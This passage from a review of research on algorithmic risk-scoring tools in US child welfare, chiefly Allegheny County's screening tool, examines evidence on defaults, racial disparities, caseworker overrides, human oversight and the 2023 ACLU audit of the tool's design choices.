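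The two studies therefore support different conclusions about Black families. Decisions improved for both groups in one study, but only White children clearly benefited in the other. The studies cover different periods, and their outcome measures depend on what officials or callers did next. Neither used hospital records, which the Colorado trial used to measure harm independently of the agency.

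### Scores and flags without a default

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county in the western United States that gave its teams an algorithmic score in December 2021. Each team, made up of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. The team could close a referral, send it to an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. A dashboard showed the score with a color from green to red, but recommended no action. Because of a technical limitation in the county's software, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

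This comparison resembles a randomized trial in that the average score was the same in both sessions and callers did not know that the time of their call might matter. After the launch, morning teams sent 48 percent of children's referrals for an assessment or investigation, while afternoon teams sent 37 percent. To tell whether the scores caused this difference, you would need to know how far apart the sessions were before the launch. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences study of about 130,000 observations, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made that design impossible. Their main regressions use between 6,800 and 22,800 observations.

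One study reports that the tool made teams less likely to pursue low-risk referrals and moved some of those they did pursue to the informal track, with little effect on high-risk referrals. The effects were small and faded after the first few months. For the lowest-risk referrals, having a score available lowered the probability of an assessment or investigation by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates were larger for referrals where the supervisor consulted the score, but supervisors chose when to do so, and those referrals may have differed in other ways.

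The researchers compared referrals whose predicted risk fell just below and just above each change of color. Teams were more likely to pursue referrals just on the red side of the change from orange to red, and to choose a formal investigation. Most of the other color changes made no difference, and one seemed to have the opposite effect, so the result is weak evidence that staff treated red as an instruction.

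*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) studied tools that agencies used during investigations, after the hotline stage. Most of the 121 counties, in eight states, used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. It flags a child when it estimates a more than 50 percent chance of another confirmed finding of maltreatment within a year. A flag usually prompts a closer look at the file and a second review by a supervisor, but does not set a default finding.

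Eiermann matched more than a million investigations from before and after counties adopted a tool, pairing children from the same county with the same race, gender, type of allegation and history of maltreatment. He left out counties that never adopted a tool because they differed in too many ways, so the study is a matched before-and-after comparison, not a difference-in-differences study. The share of investigations that ended in a confirmed finding, about one in five, fell by 0.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 4 percent.

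Confirmed findings fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children, 0.8 for Black children and 0.5 for White children. Only the declines for Hispanic and Black children were statistically significant, but the difference between the Black and White results could be due to chance. When Eiermann excluded the two months on either side of adoption, the decline for Hispanic children remained, the decline for Black children disappeared, and the rate for White children rose by a point.

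Confirmed findings rose by 2.1 points among the 10% of children at highest risk, who were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced intervention in minority families while increasing it in poor ones. But he had no access to the companies' scores and had to estimate each child's risk himself. The results by risk level also fit poorly with the overall result, a fall of 0.8 points. If the ten groups are the same size, their average is a rise of about 0.3 points.

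A fall in confirmed findings helps children only if the missing findings would have been wrong, and these data can't show whether they would have been. The tools were meant to prevent repeated maltreatment but did not detectably reduce it. Children were slightly more likely to have another confirmed finding within a year, but Eiermann found the same rise when he repeated the analysis as if the tools had been adopted a year earlier, so the tools probably did not cause it.

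### The developers' stake

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, two of the AFST's designers, co-wrote the Allegheny study of racial gaps, and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the western county study. The Allegheny paper discloses that both still work with the county and have interests in Social Data Analytics, a company that does consulting work. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did not build the tool, but Allegheny County paid for their evaluation.

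The results are still useful evidence despite these ties. The developers knew the data in detail, and they published findings unfavorable to their tools, including a gap that widened again and effects that faded. But such studies involve many choices about periods, outcomes and controls, and the two Allegheny evaluations show how much those choices matter. The most favorable conclusion, that decisions improved for both Black and White children, comes from the study the developers co-wrote. Independent researchers can ask the county for the same records, and a reanalysis that tracked the gap month by month through 2015 and 2016 would be especially useful.

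### Why defaults seem to matter more than scores

| Study | What staff saw | Comparison | Main result | Where effects differed | Whether effects lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Score, with a default to investigate at 18 or more | Black and White referrals before and after launch, plus abuse referrals | Investigation gap down 3.3 points, removal gap down 1.7 | Largest for high-risk referrals | Investigation gap grew back, except for high-risk referrals |
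| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Same tool, up to May 2018 | Trends and averages before and after launch | Accurate investigations up 2.9 points, possible small loss in closed referrals | Gain only for White children | Partly faded |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Score and color, no default | Morning and afternoon sessions | Slightly fewer low-risk referrals pursued | Little change for high-risk referrals | Faded |
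| Eiermann | Flag that prompts a review during an investigation | Matched investigations before and after adoption | Confirmed findings down 0.8 points | Down for Black and Hispanic children, up for the highest-risk tenth | No drop in repeat findings |

In Allegheny, the effects were strongest and lasted longest where the default applied. Scores without a default had little effect on high-risk referrals in the western county and did not change the investigation rate in the Colorado trial. The most likely reason is that overriding the default takes effort, since a supervisor must approve it. Screeners may also fear being blamed if they override a warning and a child is later hurt, though none of these studies tested that.

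Both papers Vaithianathan co-wrote cite the economist Alex Albright, who found that a recommendation can change decisions independently of the prediction behind it. But the comparison between the two counties is rough, because Allegheny's screeners have wide discretion over neglect referrals, while the western county's teams had to apply a legal test of imminent risk and decided as a group. A sharper test would compare Allegheny referrals that scored 17 with those that scored 18, since the families are nearly alike but only a score of 18 triggers the default. Rittenhouse and other researchers are using this threshold to study how investigations affect children.

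Haim and Vaithianathan describe an "adherence paradox" in which a tool that staff are free to ignore may change nothing, so an agency that wants it to change decisions may have to back it with a rule. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk referral unless the team gives reasons not to. That would probably make the model more influential, and equally so when it is wrong. One harm might be more high-risk investigations that end without a removal, which rose in Allegheny.

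### Why the effects fade

In the western county, the effects faded even as supervisors consulted the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have stopped taking the scores seriously, or may have learned from them and no longer needed them. The model may also have become less accurate as conditions changed. If staff had learned from the scores, they would have used that knowledge in the afternoon sessions, and the difference between sessions would have shrunk even though the tool was still improving decisions.

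Allegheny's pattern is also hard to interpret. The share of accurate investigations rose by about 10 percentage points when the tool was fully in place, then fell by about half a point a month. The share was already falling before the launch, and the later decline was not significantly steeper. Staffing also changed, and a different mix of screeners can change the average for the whole office. The 11 established screeners investigated 48 percent of children before the launch and 53 percent afterward, while the rate among all other screeners fell from 48 to 36 percent.

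A default applies to every new referral, whether or not workers still pay attention to the score, which may be why the high-risk result in Allegheny lasted. The effect of a score without a default depends on each worker's continued attention, so an agency that measures it only in the first few months is likely to overestimate it.

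## Studies of workers: when people override the score

When a score sets a default decision, a wrong score can do harm unless somebody notices the error. Allegheny County says its staff notice such errors. To see whether they do, researchers have compared decisions with the scores shown on screen, observed screeners at work and studied transcripts of team meetings.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

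Soon after the launch, a software fault created an accidental test in Allegheny. Some of the tool's searches for family records wrongly returned zeros, including for earlier contact with child welfare, so the model calculated scores from false information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the ones they should have seen. Most matched or were close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the high-risk flag.

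| On the screen | Which referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk flag | All with the flag | 66% |
| High-risk flag | Those that should not have had it | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | Those whose correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | All others | About 30% |

The result is clearest among families with middling scores. Screeners chose to investigate the underscored families about twice as often as the others, although the rates would have been equal if they had relied only on the displayed score. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators never saw the scores, so their findings give some independent support to the screeners' choices.

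Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode false flags somewhat more often than flags in general, but still investigated more than half of the falsely flagged families. The caller's report may have justified some of those investigations. In a longer study with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias among flagged referrals, meaning a tendency to follow a system even when other information contradicts it.

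Screeners could make these corrections because they had heard the allegation and could open the county's files, where the history was still correct. They had also learned to read those files before the tool existed. The screen showed no reasons for a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the files.

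Staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. Screeners who decided from the call and the files, and barely glanced at the score, would have produced the same pattern. That explanation fits the finding that, among referrals that should have had the flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. They had investigated 58 percent of such referrals before the launch and 71 percent afterward. If the flag had caused all of that increase, the rate should have stayed closer to 58 percent where the fault hid the flag. Screeners may have learned from the tool to give family history more weight, or the other changes in the office that summer may have played a part.

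### What the tool would have done alone

Staff also narrowed the racial gap in investigations by overriding the tool. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children in Allegheny would have been 20 percentage points if the AFST had decided alone, compared with an actual gap of 9 points.

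County employees then told the researchers that they had used the wrong data. The children's ID numbers contained errors, and the county had a better way to exclude families with open cases. The county sent new files on April 27, 2022, and two days later the researchers published new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

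| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only flagged referrals | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The correction did not change the main finding, but it changed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using the tool did so for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate. They also object to judging staff by how well staff predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

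The estimated racial gap for the tool alone depends on the cutoff. Investigating every score of 15 or more would have covered 59 percent of these Black and White children, while staff investigated 47 percent. Investigating only flagged children would have covered 27 percent. A cutoff that matched the staff's total would fall between those two rules, so its racial gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points, still well above the staff's 7.

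When the Associated Press reported the research in April 2022, county officials called it hypothetical and said that workers could always override the tool. The county has never let the AFST decide alone, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tool had widened the racial gap in Allegheny. Cheng and colleagues asked a hypothetical question because critics fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision. Their estimate suggests what could happen to the gap if it did.

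County officials also credit the tool with narrowing the gap, citing the before-and-after evaluation they commissioned. The two findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues, like the county's evaluators, compared staff before they had the tool with staff using it, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone.

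An invented example shows how seeing the scores can help staff reduce the racial gap in investigations, even when the gap in the scores is larger. Suppose that 70 of every 100 Black families and 50 of every 100 White families get high scores. Without seeing the scores, staff investigate 60 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 50 percent of the high-scoring White families and 30 percent of everyone else. They therefore investigate 51 Black families and 40 White families, a gap of 11. Once they see the scores, staff investigate 60 percent of high-scoring families of either race and still investigate 30 percent of everyone else. The totals become 51 and 45, and the gap falls to 6. Under a rule of investigating every high-scoring family and no others, the gap would be 20.

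The studies disagree about how much the gap narrowed after the launch. It fell by 3.3 points in the analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues and by only 0.7 points in the corrected data above, while Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change. They cover different periods and exclude different referrals.

Workers narrowed the racial gap, though most of those interviewed were not trying to, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers who interviewed them. They thought the tool scored families too high for past contact with public agencies, which is more common among Black families, so correcting for old records family by family also reduced the gap. One worker saw no reason to count a prison term that had ended ten years earlier.

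### Guessing at the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. They saw staff use facts the model lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, staff sent a low-scoring referral for investigation because the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting. Screeners also discounted strings of referrals from parents reporting each other during a custody fight.

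They knew much less about the model. The county publishes its technical reports online but deliberately told screeners little about how the tool works, because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. One screener asked the interviewer what data the tool used. Screeners made a game of guessing the score before it appeared, and some ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. They often guessed well but also picked up false beliefs. Many thought every extra person on a referral raised the score, but the model gives the number of children a negative weight. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

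The county feared that workers would adjust their entries to change the score, and secrecy about the model didn't fully prevent this. The 2018 version uses the broad type of allegation, which the screener enters. One worker who knew this avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when extra entries might raise the score unfairly.

Several workers felt pressure to agree with the tool. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk flag. Nobody knew of an official limit, but one supervisor said "someone's watching." Some workers admitted they occasionally followed a flag against their own judgment. Staff also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious. When they questioned a score in the comment box, they tended to get a reply defending it, and some stopped commenting. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often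 than they used to.

Pressure could also come from investigators, who complained to one supervisor about weak cases they had received because of a flag. The supervisor couldn't easily explain those cases to them, since investigators don't see the scores. Another time, the same supervisor closed a referral that scored 13, partly to spare investigators the work.

Workers were unreliable judges of the tool's influence on them. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched that screener switch from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, even though the score was below the level that triggered the flag. "I have to recommend it," the screener said. Interviews alone would have missed this, so workers' claims to ignore the score deserve some doubt.

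Screeners resisted the score partly because it predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they wanted to know whether the child was safe now. One pointed out that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, because nobody else can remove a child. Others found the score useful when they were undecided, or when they worried that a dirty house was prejudicing them. The study covers only 13 people in one office, and the researchers saw screeners use the tool for seven recommendations, so it can't show how common these reactions were.

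### Explaining disagreement away

Meetings leave a fuller record than interviews because workers have to give each other reasons. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. Teams reviewed and discussed the family's history and the new report. For a random subset of referrals, they then opened a risk score from 1 to 20, which came without a recommended action.

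Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that matched the team's view. Mid-range scores annoyed people. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number," and another called such scores useless. The display also showed how often children with each score later entered foster care, but the teams discussed only the score.

When an extreme score contradicted a team's judgment, its members usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to facts such as a parent's drinking, or that it missed the context. One team closed a neglect referral with a score of 19 after noting that the child was not malnourished and had soap to wash with. Some of these explanations were sound, since the model did not use the current report, but others rested on mistakes. For example, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model's data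 did not include criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 made a team reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 prompted workers to contact colleagues who already had an open referral on the family. They also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but that test was weak. Within its margin of error, a family with a score of 20 could have three times the odds of being investigated as a family with a score of 1.

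A team could close a high-scoring referral without contradicting the model, since only 35 percent of children who scored 20 entered foster care within two years. The transcripts come from early in the tool's use, and workers knew researchers were recording them. The transcripts show how teams defended their decisions, but nobody checked whether the families whose referrals they closed were safe.

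### Whether oversight excuses a flawed tool

Allegheny County has told the public that the AFST causes few, if any, unintended harms because workers are willing to use their own discretion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) treats such statements as part of a wider problem. He reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

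The first step of his argument is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks those staff to find its mistakes. But people follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In several US courts, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

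When an agency relies on oversight that doesn't work, the promise of a human check makes a poor tool look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the employees who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

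Allegheny's wrong scores are evidence that the first step doesn't hold as a general rule. Green mentions them only briefly, alongside a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Kawakami and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. In many experiments the algorithm has all the relevant information that the person has, so the person can improve on it only by reasoning better. A screener can improve on the score by knowing something the model doesn't, such as that the father is in jail. But Allegheny's staff did worse with false flags, and the Douglas County teams' confidence in their overrides isn't evidence that the overrides were right.

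Allegheny's screeners corrected many individual decisions, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that their overrides helped the county find the fault in the software. Staff who doubted the tool reported being told why it was right. The county also presented their freedom to disagree as a safeguard while tracking how often they used it. It had a legitimate reason to track this, because it had bought the tool to address inconsistent human judgment. An agency that wants both consistency and independent checks needs to tell its workers which overrides it wants, and Allegheny's workers didn't know which ones the county wanted.

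Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to get public approval. Much of the evidence about Allegheny's staff came from an accident after the launch, so a county could not have provided such evidence in 2016 without a trial. A county could run a trial on old referrals, with no risk to a family, by mixing in deliberately wrong scores to see which ones staff catch.

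### What staff need to catch a mistake

Allegheny's screeners had a source of information that the fault did not affect. That protection would be weaker if the same software produced both the scores and the summaries of the files, because one error could corrupt both. The protection also depends on screeners' skills, which may fade. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners said they had never done the job without the tool.

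Checking takes time as well. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes per referral. The two Allegheny supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, though they were reviewing work that screeners had already done. One screener said they usually followed the tool more when in a hurry. Nobody has tested how much extra time would help, so the case for it rests on remarks like this and on research in other fields that links time pressure to overreliance.

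Staff also need to be able to disagree with the score without too much extra work. Allegheny made it harder to close a flagged referral than to investigate a low-scoring one, and staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The extra work may have discouraged them from closing flagged referrals, but fear of missing a child in danger could have the same effect. To distinguish between these causes, the county could stop requiring a written explanation for closing a random half of flagged referrals and see whether staff closed more of the wrongly flagged ones.

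Most obviously, screeners lack feedback on outcomes. A screener who guesses a score finds out within seconds whether the guess was right, but seldom learns what happened to the child. With practice, screeners therefore get better at predicting the score but learn little about when the model is wrong. The county could send each screener the results of the investigations that followed their referrals, and tell them which closed cases were followed by a confirmed finding or a child's hospitalization.

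## Audits: who checks the design choices

Better feedback would help screeners recognize a wrong score, but screeners can't change the settings behind every score. Designers and officials choose which records the model uses, how it turns probabilities into scores, which child's score the screener sees, and how high a score must be to trigger the default. Some of these choices get little scrutiny because they look technical. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the AFST's designers called their cutoff for selecting variables "rather arbitrary" and said they had chosen it by trial and error. A different cutoff might have changed whether a parent's mental health treatment affected the family's score.

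*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST published in 2023, cites that footnote to argue that technical settings are policy decisions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) carried out the audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose work truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used.

### What the auditors could test

The ACLU requested data and documents from Allegheny County about two years before publishing its findings. The county supplied anonymized records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. This was almost the same data the designers had used to build Version 2. The county also supplied the weights for several versions of the model and three months of data from the live system in early 2021. The auditors could therefore recalculate scores under different rules and retrain the model without certain records to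 see what changed.

Most of the auditors' results apply to the model the county was using in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1. (The county dates its Version 3 to July 2019, so the two sets of labels don't match.) By the time the auditors wrote their paper, the county had moved to a newer version. The auditors had its weights but not its training data or live scores, so they couldn't test it in the same way. They believed the county was still using several of the same design choices.

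The auditors, like the designers, measured accuracy against removals from the home, so their results can't show which children were in danger. They avoided judging whether the tool was fair, and used the designers' measures to show how much the settings mattered.

### Twenty bands and one score per household

To create the scores, the designers ranked the children in their test data by predicted probability of removal and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups. A child who scores 20 today has a predicted probability that would have been in the top 5 percent of the test data. The score is easy to mistake for a level of danger, but it describes a child's place in a ranking. Fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed.

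A household's highest score counts for everyone in it. In the audit's example, a family's three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the youngest, but the oldest child's score places the whole family under the high-risk default.

This rule affects large families most. In the test data, 15 percent of children scored 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of n children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15 percent for one child, 39 percent for three and 56 percent for five. Siblings share many records, so the real increase is smaller.

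The household rule also widens the racial gap. When the auditors scored each child separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell into most score levels. Under the county's rule, the model labeled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. A household counts as Black if the referral names at least one Black person. Family size doesn't fully explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

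The county has a good reason not to rely on the alleged victim's score alone. A policy older than the tool requires its staff to assess every child on a referral, and an investigator who visits for one child can check on the others. But the county could follow that policy and still show the screener each child's score. In the audit's example, the screener would then know that the high score belonged to a teenager the caller hadn't been worried about.

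Household scores also complicate the accuracy figures. The designers generally reported accuracy for each child, although screeners see one result per household. The auditors tested the model with six combinations of scores and outcomes, and it often looked best with the designers' method. Some combinations closer to actual use had a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps.

The auditors also checked how well the model ranked children of different races against each other. An ordinary AUC for Black children compares Black children who were removed from home with other Black children only, but a hotline has to rank all children together. On a measure that compares children across groups, the model did significantly worse for Black children.

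### Who chose the threshold

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the county set the high-risk threshold to catch as many children as possible at heightened risk of death or near-fatal injury from abuse. But a threshold score of 18 could have caught at most half of the 18 referrals that the designers could check against this goal. A lower threshold would have caught more, but the county would have had to investigate many more families. Statistics alone can't determine how many extra investigations are acceptable.

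The auditors left the effects of changing these rules to a separate paper. Stapleton and colleagues' estimates for the tool acting alone suggest that the threshold also affects the racial gap in investigations.

### Records that never expire

Many of the model's variables cover a limited period, such as the past year, but others record whether something has ever happened. One variable is set to 1 if anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether they were convicted. If a parent spent one night in jail at 19, the variable could still be 1 when the parent is 35, even for a new partner's children, because the model uses data on everyone on the referral.

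State rules limit how long the county can keep some maltreatment reports. The county deletes an unfounded report after one year and 120 days, and the model can no longer use it. Confirmed reports last longer, in some cases until the child turns 23. The jail variable has no such limit, so the model can still use an arrest that did not lead to a conviction decades after an unfounded neglect report would have been deleted.

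These permanent marks are more common in Black households:

| Share of households on referrals, 2010–2014 | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

When the auditors retrained the model without any of the "ever" variables, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so it ranked about two fewer of every 1,000 pairs of children correctly. Leaving out all juvenile probation data lowered the AUC by the same amount, but it would have reduced the share of families with a probation record who got the high-risk label by more than 10 percent.

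The auditors conclude that these records burden families without meaningfully improving the model's accuracy. The designers had already given up a little accuracy for simplicity when they chose the simplest model whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, and they could have done the same for fairness.

But leaving out the "ever" variables, which mark parents permanently, also did little to narrow the racial gap in the model's recommendations. Among referrals with at least five people's records, the model had recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without the "ever" variables, the gap fell only from 17.4 points to 15.6, probably because other variables carry much of the same information. The main reason to drop them is therefore their effect on individual parents, who can't improve their score by changing how they live.

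Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a blog post defending the tool, replies that a parent's control over a risk factor has nothing to do with whether it puts a child at risk. That is a fair point about prediction but a weaker defense of these particular variables, since the model predicted removals almost as well without them.

### Disability and the Justice Department

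Version 2.1 had three variables from behavioral health records. They showed whether the child or the alleged perpetrator had ever used county-funded services, and how recently a parent had. They didn't capture therapy that a parent pays for privately. The auditors found that, among people who were identical in every other variable, those whose alleged perpetrator had a history of using these services scored up to three points higher. That can raise a score from 15 to 18, which triggers the default.

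The county has removed some disability-related data, but not always on principle. Version 2 lost some benefits data because the format had changed. The newer version, which the auditors could only partly examine, includes mental health diagnoses, as the first version did.

The Associated Press reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023) that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had been looking at the tool. Several people had filed civil rights complaints in the fall of 2022, and two sources said the department's lawyers had urged them to. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, filed one for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans disability discrimination, and the complaint raised concerns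 about how the tool assesses a family's risk.

The county told Ho and Burke that it had not heard from the department. It defended the data as predictive and said it was no surprise that parents with disabilities might need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that using such variables means judging parents by traits they can't change instead of by their behavior. The department declined to comment, and the full extent of its interest was unknown. The article describes complaints and confidential conversations, not a finding that the county broke the law.

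### The reviews the county commissioned

Allegheny County spent roughly $1.19 million on developing the tool, with support from foundations, and about $405,000 of that went to two outside evaluations. One was an impact evaluation, whose second phase was published as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). The other was a process evaluation of how the county introduced the tool. The county had also obtained an ethical analysis before the launch.

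Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill based their analysis on two papers by the designers. They approved the tool provided that the county trained its staff, monitored the results, limited access to scores, and paid for services that worked. They accepted that biased records could exaggerate a family's risk. They considered this less serious than in policing because a high score would lead to a closer look and an offer of help, an argument that assumes families experience an investigation as help.

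Dare and Gambrill also wanted rules on using the records of relatives who were not the main concern of a call. In its written response, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services proposed no such rules and said that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see the same data. The ethicists had also pointed to signs that compulsory field screens reduced racial disparities. The county nevertheless made those visits compulsory for fewer young children when it launched the tool, though it encouraged staff to use them at their discretion.

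Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, did the process evaluation, which appears in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019). It interviewed 23 staff members before the launch and a dozen people afterward, including a family court judge, service providers and foundation representatives. The firm's list of outside interviewees includes no parents. The judge supported the tool but admitted not knowing enough to examine the algorithm, and instead trusted the people who had presented it.

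In the firm's second survey of screeners, in early 2017, 15 of 18 said that scores seemed inaccurate at least occasionally, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that some of the scores from that period were wrong. The evaluators recommended that the county keep fixing technical problems and increase "user buy-in." They suggested a target of 85 percent of screeners using the tool always or almost always, when only 7 of the 18 did so. They did not recommend checking a sample of the scores that screeners doubted, which might have exposed the fault.

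| | Ethical analysis | Process evaluation | 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | County asked whether the plan was ethical | County asked how the launch was going | Auditors chose their own questions |
| Access | Designers' papers | Interviews, surveys and documents | Case records, model weights and some live data |
| Independence | Reviewers belonged to the winning consortium | Firm worked under a county contract | No county contract, but the ACLU was already a critic |
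| Power | Recommendations, with a written reply | Recommendations | None |

Dare had worked with the designers before the contract, co-writing a 2012 study with several of them. Samant and Horowitz, who worked on the audit, also came to it with a position, having criticized such tools in the ACLU's earlier survey. HRDAG's later summary of the audit, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, is unreliable in places. It lists race as an input, which the county denies and the audit does not claim. It also says that the Justice Department's concern prompted the audit, but the ACLU had the data by July 2021, well before the complaints. The audit is more careful than the summary, and other researchers with the same data could check its calculations.

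### The county's replies

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later reviewed the research on the tool without citing the audit. The evaluation section of the county's public page describes the ethical analysis and the two commissioned evaluations but not the audit.

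The county had answered some of the same criticisms in 2019. It acknowledged that the tool gave high scores (15 to 20) to 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of White children, and that variables such as criminal history could introduce racial bias even though race was not an input. It called for continued monitoring. It also argued that removal is a reasonable outcome to predict because a judge makes the decision and parents, children and the county all have lawyers.

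The county's main defense in 2024 was that racial gaps had narrowed since the launch. It cited an 83 percent fall in the gap in investigations among the highest-risk referrals, based on a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues. In their 2026 version, the fall was about 65 percent. That is still a large improvement, but it doesn't answer the auditors' question of whether different settings would have treated families better than the county's.

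### What would make an audit matter

The ACLU's auditors had good access but no power, and their results came out after the county had replaced the model. An agency could avoid the delay by giving auditors each new version, with its training data, before staff start using it. The auditors could then compare several settings while officials could still choose among them. They would also need live data once the model was in use, since faults like the one in Allegheny's first version may appear only then.

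Auditors also need the right to publish, or their findings may stay hidden from the public for years, as the Eticas Foundation's did in Latin America. An agency should have to answer each finding in writing, as Allegheny did for the ethical analysis it commissioned. Written answers may change little, though, unless someone outside the agency, such as a county council, can delay a new version of the tool until the agency answers satisfactorily.

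A useful audit would also test models against outcomes other than removals. The ACLU's result on jail and probation records would be more persuasive if a model without them did just as well at identifying children who later went to the hospital with injuries. If that model missed more injured children, the county would have a stronger case for keeping the records.

The ban on diversity, equity and inclusion research in the 2026 federal grants could hinder tests for racial disparity. Its terms neither define such research nor mention these tests, and the Administration for Children and Families applies the ban only as far as the law and court orders permit. The ban also covers accessibility, so it could also hinder tests for bias against disabled parents. Compliance with the ban was a factor in choosing the grant winners, which may have discouraged applicants from proposing such tests.

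The ban applies only to the grant money, so a state could pay for the tests from another budget. The agency must also approve each project's plans before work begins, so a state could include a comparison of error rates by race in its plan to find out whether the grant can pay for it.

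## Interviews and surveys: what families and the public accept

Auditors can measure how a tool treats different families, but not whether those families accept it. To find that out, researchers have held workshops with parents and caseworkers, interviewed parents at length and surveyed the public. Many of the parents objected to the models' mistakes, but they also didn't want the agency to get better at finding families like theirs.

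### Workshops with parents and workers

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops in 2018 with 83 people in the United States, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers (*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, 2019). Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system. The researchers, who included two of the AFST's designers, recommended more transparency and better communication.

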